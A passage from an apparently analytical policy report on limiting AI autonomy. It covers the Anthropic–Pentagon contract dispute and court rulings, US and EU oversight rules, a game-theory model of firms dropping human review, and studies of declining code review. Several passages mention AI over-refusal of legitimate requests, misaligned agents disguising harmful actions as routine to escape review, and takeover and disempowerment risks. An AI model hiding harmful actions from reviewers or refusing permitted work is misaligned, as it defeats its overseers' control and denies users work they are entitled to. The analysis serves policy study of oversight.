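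The reviews can still help. Named officials must approve a weapon twice, which makes it hard for them to claim later that nobody knew how it worked. Engineers know in advance that they must build in limits and a way to switch functions off. Congress can ask for the results and withhold money if it dislikes them. These arrangements work best against accidents, which the military also wants to avoid.

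They work less well when a commander would gain by using less human judgement. Because "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, the department can decide that a faster war calls for less human judgement and still comply. An outside body could resist that only if it had access to the test results and the power to stop a weapon, and the directive creates no such body. The directive's working group consists entirely of federal employees and serving military personnel.

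The directive offers little protection against disempowerment beyond keeping commanders involved in decisions about force. A government that needs many soldiers depends on their willingness to serve and obey, which gives citizens some influence over how it uses force. Citizens lose much of that influence if a few officers can direct thousands of armed drones, even when every drone passes both reviews and a commander carefully considers each mission.

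## Anthropic's contract limits and US government procurement

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from private companies, and both sides can use the sale to limit autonomy. The buyer can require that a person be able to approve or stop an agent's actions, and the supplier can refuse to sell for certain uses. These limits need no new law and can cover military systems that the EU AI Act excludes.

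Anthropic set two such limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove them, and the two sides have been in court since March.

### What Anthropic's contracts ruled out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

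Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these prohibitions. It could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The military version included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a journalist or another contractor.

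The ban on autonomous warfare was also fairly narrow. It did not stop the military from using Claude to help plan attacks that officers then approved, as the military reportedly did in the war with Iran.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

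Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

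The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

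Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### The case for each side

Anthropic said it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could be grave. It defended its prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still violate people's rights. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

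The reliability argument is strong because a developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. But it supports only a temporary limit. If Claude became more accurate than a trained soldier, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse, and someone would have to decide when it had reached that point. The surveillance argument doesn't weaken as models improve, since a more capable model could be used to watch more people.

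The Pentagon's best argument is that publicly accountable officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a defence secretary's money, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war into its contracts, the military would have to follow different rules for every product. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. That would work badly for an officer facing an incoming missile, who would have little time to call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

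The Pentagon also needs tools that work when it uses them, because a refusal that would only delay an epidemiologist could be fatal in combat. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

Testing might not reveal such refusals in advance. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 10,000 would get through a test of 1,000 requests without refusing any about 90% of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers said at a July hearing that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them.

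That argument supports Anthropic's position at least as much as the government's. If the department cannot predict whether Claude will refuse a legitimate order, it also cannot predict whether Claude will attack the wrong target. This uncertainty is a reason to keep a person in charge of the weapon, whichever company supplies the model.

The argument from democracy is better, but it doesn't justify everything the government did. It gives the Pentagon good grounds to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but much weaker grounds to punish a company that declines to sell. A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" is also only as strict as the law, and the law on autonomous weapons is mostly a directive that the Pentagon can revise by itself. The most democratic solution would be for Congress to decide both questions. Until it does, a contract can at best settle them temporarily.

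### Two statutes and two rulings

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. PBS reports that the administration then removed the labels and took other steps so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

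The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
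| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main effect | Ends the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic and orders by eight other agencies to stop using its products | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She also held that a company openly enforcing its usage terms is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model and argued only that it could no longer trust the company.

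Lin thought it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with a law for essential suppliers and then call it a security threat. This is some of her weaker evidence, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and distrust may matter most in that situation. Michael's email of 4 March is stronger evidence, because an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably not have been close to signing a contract with the company a day after the designation.

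The D.C. Circuit read its statute differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as a way to "manipulate" the product, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their concern was that the company could train its contract terms into the model, so that a defence system might fail when the military needed it.

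Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. He held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of the company's public statements. The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motive and also applied different statutes. Katsas did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor will now have to accept the defence secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

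### Limits built into the model

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters beyond Anthropic because the court treated the ability to train refusals into a model as the source of the risk, which makes a supplier's most effective kind of limit legally dangerous. Trained refusals are harder for a customer to get around than a contract term, which is easy to break if the supplier cannot monitor it.

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The government would still have to find a significant risk to national security and show that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available,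 so a minor restriction, such as a refusal to write spam, would presumably not qualify.

The factual basis for the majority's concern is debatable. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before operational use, so the department could keep a version that works and reject a successor that refuses too much. Such tests can miss rare refusals, as the arithmetic above shows, but that is true of every supplier's models.

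### The rival suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. MeriTalk cites Michael as saying that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. It was deploying OpenAI and Google models on classified networks instead, and had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. It also says the Pentagon will not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit adds little to existing rules, though it sounds similar to Anthropic's prohibition. It applies only where those rules require human control, and Directive 3000.09 does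 not require a human in the loop. If the Pentagon loosens its policy, the contractual limit may loosen too.

OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards in place. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Still, a safeguard that actually blocked a lawful military use would seem to expose OpenAI to the same objection that the D.C. Circuit accepted against Anthropic.

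Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google took Anthropic's side, though this did not change what their employers were willing to sell. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief the employees wrote in a personal capacity, along with others from former service secretaries and former national security officials.

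Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the loss is at least ten times the most that the 2025 agreement could have paid. Anthropic has an interest in showing harm, but even a much smaller loss would make the next supplier think carefully before refusing.

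On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

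The government has continued to work with Anthropic despite blacklisting it. In April, the company gave government partners access to its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss further collaboration.

### Rules for civilian agencies

Outside national security, the main federal rule on human oversight is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system that an agency uses to decide disability claims would qualify.

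For such systems, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact;
- monitor it for poor performance and harm once it is running;
- train the people who operate it;
- ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal and, where appropriate, have a person review it;
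- seek feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system, though its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the memorandum requires that someone be able to intervene, but it does not limit autonomy or set a minimum number of decisions that a person must examine. The term "principal basis" is also open to the same evasion as "primarily" in California's SB 947.

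The memorandum binds the agency that uses the system. A company that wants a stricter limit has to put it in the contract, but the government has sought to restrict such limits. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, proposed a standard clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing to produce results because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The GSA has since revised the clause, so the March wording is evidence of what the government wanted from suppliers, not of what they have signed.

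Suppose a vendor sells a benefits agency an AI agent that assesses claims, on condition that an official approves every refusal. If the law allows the agency to refuse claims automatically, this condition conflicts with a licence for any lawful purpose. If the condition were dropped, the claimant's protection would depend on how the agency interprets "suitable" oversight under M-25-21. An agency with a backlog of 100,000 claims might decide that a supervisor monitoring a dashboard is enough.

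The March draft had a reasonable aim. Taxpayers should not have to pay for a system whose maker can decide which government programmes deserve its help, and a vendor's policy might reflect commercial caution or politics more than safety. But a narrower clause could address that problem by forbidding vendors to withdraw service for political reasons, while letting them exclude uses for which their own tests show the product is unreliable.

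### When purchasing power holds a limit

The clearest example of a government contract that capped AI autonomy is Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which the Pentagon abandoned. While Anthropic supplied Claude to the department under Anthropic's usage policy, the terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. No clear example has emerged, in the United States or abroad, of a government buyer whose own standard contract terms limit how independently an agent may act.

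A buyer can still make a limit last more easily than a supplier can. Hegseth's January memo changed what the Pentagon would accept from every AI company at once. If the memo had required a person to approve each target, companies that wanted the Pentagon's money would have had to build that approval step into their products. The department could also have tested the control before paying and inspected the logs afterwards, which Anthropic could not do from outside.

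The weakness of a limit that depends on purchasing power is that a buyer who loses interest in it can drop it just as quickly. A city council that requires human approval of every benefit refusal can delete the requirement when its budget shrinks. Such a limit is most secure where the buyer itself suffers from the agent's mistakes, as a hospital does when an agent orders the wrong drug, and least secure where the harm falls on people outside the contract, such as the Americans a surveillance programme would watch.

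A supplier can enforce a limit on an unwilling buyer only while the buyer has no alternative. Claude was among the first advanced models on classified networks, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but the Pentagon replaced Claude in most uses within months. The supplier must also be able to survive the buyer's reaction. Lin's ruling helps because it prevents the government from cutting a company off from customers unrelated to defence, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to treat a refusal as a security risk in its own supply chain.

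Anthropic's two prohibitions would have reduced takeover risk only slightly. They kept Claude from choosing human targets by itself, but the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, in which a misaligned model could gain access to other computers. Anthropic also cannot see or stop a deployed model. That fact helped it most in court, but it also means that only the Pentagon and its contractors can notice when a model misbehaves.

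The prohibition on mass surveillance is more relevant to disempowerment, because a model that reads every message can replace officials who might refuse orders or talk to the press, much as drones can replace soldiers. Anthropic's refusal preserved the check those officials provide only for its own product, and an agency can now buy a different product.

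## What limits cost when rivals do not keep them

When Anthropic kept its two limits, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Most companies face a milder form of this competitive pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to gradually weaken limits on delegation. The strength of the pressure depends on how much of a burden oversight is and whether a law or an agreement puts the same burden on rivals.

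### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same service and use AI agents to provide it. Each decides whether to keep human review of what its agents do. The profits below are invented for illustration.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

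If B keeps review, A earns 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gains 1 by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop review and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

The game assumes that both firms are worse off when neither reviews than when both do. This is plausible if competition forces them to pass the savings from skipping review on to customers while they still pay for their agents' mistakes. The assumption is wrong for work in which review catches almost nothing, because dropping review there is an improvement.

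A law can change the result. Suppose it requires review and fines a firm 5 if the authority catches it skipping review. If the authority detects a share p of violations, the expected fine is 5p. Dropping review gains a firm 1 before any fine, so a firm does better by keeping it when 5p is greater than 1, or when detection exceeds 20%. At a detection rate of 25%, the expected fine is 1.25. Both firms then keep review, because dropping it would earn a firm 2.75 rather than 3 if its rival reviews, and 0.75 rather than 1 if its rival doesn't.

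In general, a fine deters violations only if the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the fine. If a company saves 0.5% of its turnover by neglecting oversight and risks the EU AI Act's usual maximum fine of 3%, the authorities would have to catch more than one violation in six. That may be hard. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

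Suppose that B operates where the law doesn't apply, so it drops review without risking a fine. At a detection rate of 25%, A still keeps review, because it earns 1 by keeping it and would expect to earn only 0.75 by dropping it. B, meanwhile, earns 4. Without the law, A would also drop review and would earn 2, so it has a good reason to lobby against the law. If B uses its higher profits to take over A's customers, more and more of the work goes unreviewed despite the law.

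The EU AI Act partly avoids this problem because it also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU and systems whose output is used there, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. An American vendor of hiring agents has the same duties as a German one when it sells to a European employer. But the Act cannot equalise costs between employers, because a European carmaker that supervises its hiring agent may compete with a carmaker abroad that does not supervise its own.

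### A company that doubled its output of code

The game does not show how much real firms save by dropping review. Software companies offer the best evidence, because their records show who inspected each change to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they produced within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for inspection before it becomes part of the program.

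The company reached its target in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of this increase may have had other causes. He et al. compared developers only with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.46.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Review changed as a result:

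| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, the company would have needed about 31% more human reviews in April 2026 to meet its old standard of reviewing 89% of pull requests. To keep the share with a written comment at 39%, it would have needed about 86% more reviews with comments. The extra work would probably have been greater than these percentages, since the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

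Human review was a bottleneck. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than comparable ones, and the company kept pace by letting work bypass its reviewers. It never tried to double output while holding human review constant, so nobody knows how much of the gain it would have kept. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so most firms probably gain less.

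Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the lost reviews had been catching few problems. But He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures would also miss a change that a misaligned agent had hidden well.

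AI developers show a similar pattern in their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of changes formally reviewed by someone other than the author was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. For people who operate fleets of agents, the share reviewed this way fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Public repositories may not reflect how these organisations treat their most sensitive internal code, but weak review would matter most for takeover risk in the competition to build AI.

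### More code than releases

A company can produce more code without producing more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their coding activity by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

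Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. With equal weights for the two, chosen here for simplicity, a stage of production with that elasticity would follow the formula

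Y = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort and Y is output. If A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%, because the work then waits for people.

The study therefore suggests that a firm that keeps people involved could give up much of the gain from better AI. Removing them also becomes more tempting as AI improves. But the 30% figure does not measure how much a firm loses through oversight, because the human stages also include deciding what to build and whether it is ready, and the study did not observe what happened when firms removed them. Unreviewed releases might have come faster and failed more often. The study is also somewhat reassuring about disempowerment, because a firm that cannot easily replace human effort still depends on people.

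Consumer data suggest that faster production may bring firms less than they expect. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. If AI mainly helps firms take users from one another, each has a reason to speed up even though together they gain little, much as in the game. Alternatively, users may need more time to find the new apps.

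### Estimates of the cost of compliance

There are few direct estimates of what oversight rules cost. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says that no reliable calculations exist for the AI Act, because most of it did not yet apply. It repeats a 2021 estimate that a provider of high-risk AI would pay at most about €10,000 if it already followed standard business procedures, and that some providers would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These sums cover all duties for high-risk systems, including documentation and data quality, so human oversight is only part of the cost.

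For the whole EU, the estimate was €100–500 million a year for compliance and about €100 million for verification. The European Commission expected both to rise by an average of 34% if companies had to comply without technical standards, which would add €68–204 million a year.

The estimate of a 34% average cost increase has a weak basis. It comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, and others expected smaller increases. The average is 34% only if the 40% who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57%. The survey may also have had as few as 15 respondents, since the published percentages would fit that number.

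The €10,000 estimate also leaves out what may be the largest cost of human oversight, the reviewers' time. For the employer whose hiring agent handles 100,000 applications a year, two minutes of human attention per application would cost about €130,000 a year at €40 an hour, the labour cost that the Commission uses elsewhere in the document. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require this much review, which partly explains why the official estimate is so low. But even this much review would cost only about €1.30 per application, which many employers could afford.

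### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them in its Digital Omnibus package. Businesses of all sizes, business associations and public authorities had complained that they could not meet the deadline. In one consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty.

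They argued mainly that the tools for complying were missing. The technical standards were late, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The broader motive for the package was competitiveness, as the European Commission argued that accumulated rules had sometimes harmed European companies. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though this covers the whole package and not just the AI Act.

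Consumer associations and other NGOs, along with some standards bodies and citizens, objected that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The objection is reasonable, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money when rivals that had waited got more time. If companies learn that deadlines move, fewer will prepare for the next one. NGOs and trade unions also warned against lowering protection.

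The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with a final date in case these never arrived. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the law that the Council and Parliament agreed, sets fixed dates instead. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as the law firm CMS (2026) reports, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

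Fixed start dates are better for oversight than waiting for standards, because waiting would have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. But the delay will last beyond December 2027 for some products. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties apply can keep selling the same system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A vendor could release a hiring agent in November 2027 and sell it for years without the controls that Article 14 requires. Agents built on fast-changing models may not stay unchanged for long, but the rule gives vendors a reason to put off improvements.

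The same law weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent and trained overseers.

The postponement is only partial evidence that competition erodes limits. Companies asked for relief and the Commission cited competitiveness, but the missing standards would be an obstacle even if Europe had no foreign rivals.

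### Attempts at shared restraint

Firms can also escape the dilemma by agreeing to keep a limit together. Suppose the two firms in the game compete every year, and each promises to keep review until it sees the other drop it. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, because both firms then earn 2 instead of 3. The agreement holds unless a firm values each year's profit at less than half of the previous year's.

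The agreement is less likely to hold if cheating is hard to detect. If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheating firm gains 1 in each of those years before losing anything, and the agreement holds only if each firm values next year's profit at about 71% or more of this year's. The agreement also fails if a firm believes that the first company to build a sufficiently capable AI will win permanently, since later years would then hardly matter.

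There were several attempts at such restraint in 2026. Employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

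The evaluators are the most useful part of this because they could help people notice sooner when a company has dropped a safeguard. But the companies have agreed only to be monitored, and neither pledge limits how much they may delegate to their agents or how fast they may develop new ones.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". In the game, it adds no fine. An auditor might still make cheating easier to detect if rivals or the public see its findings. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had also vowed never to "stifle"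 AI, so companies have little reason to expect the government to punish those that abandon the accord.

An accord among American companies does not cover their Chinese rivals. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel could help each government learn about the other's failures, but the announcement did not commit either government to a limit on AI. They also used different names for the talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

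### Whether oversight can pay for itself

A firm that reviews its agents' work might avoid expensive mistakes and win customers who trust it more. If these benefits add more than 1 to its profit in the game, the firm keeps review without any law, and the dilemma disappears. The European Commission has expressed a similar hope that complying with its rules can become a competitive advantage.

Whether review pays depends heavily on how a firm does it. Take again the firm whose agent performs 10,000 actions a month, one of them harmful on average. If reviewing an action takes 30 seconds and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the sums are as follows:

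| Review | Cost per month | Harmful actions stopped per month | Review pays if a harmful action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, reviewer catches 80% | $5,000 | 0.80 | $6,250 |
| Every action, reviewer catches 20% | $5,000 | 0.20 | $25,000 |
| A well-chosen twentieth, reviewer catches 80% | $250 | 0.72 | about $350 |

A firm that picks the right actions to review may therefore lose nothing by keeping people involved, even if its rivals don't. Choosing those actions well is hard, and a misaligned agent would try to make its harmful actions look routine. The calculation also leaves out delay, which is far more damaging to a trading firm than to a benefits office.

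Failures can be expensive. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training and spend more computing on monitoring. But the company used monitoring software rather than having a person approve each action. In Anthropic's experiment, software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. A firm that wants fewer failures may choose automated oversight, which helps against misbehaving agents but does not keep people in charge of ordinary decisions.

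How much a supplier gains from being trusted depends on the customer. A hospital may pay more for an agent that waits for a doctor's approval, but the Pentagon dropped a supplier for insisting on limits.

Even a careful firm counts only the losses it would bear itself. It will pay to stop an agent from sending its own money to the wrong account. A takeover would harm people everywhere, but the firm can lose no more than it owns. Disempowerment might cost the firm nothing, since it keeps the savings from replacing its staff while everyone shares the loss of political influence.
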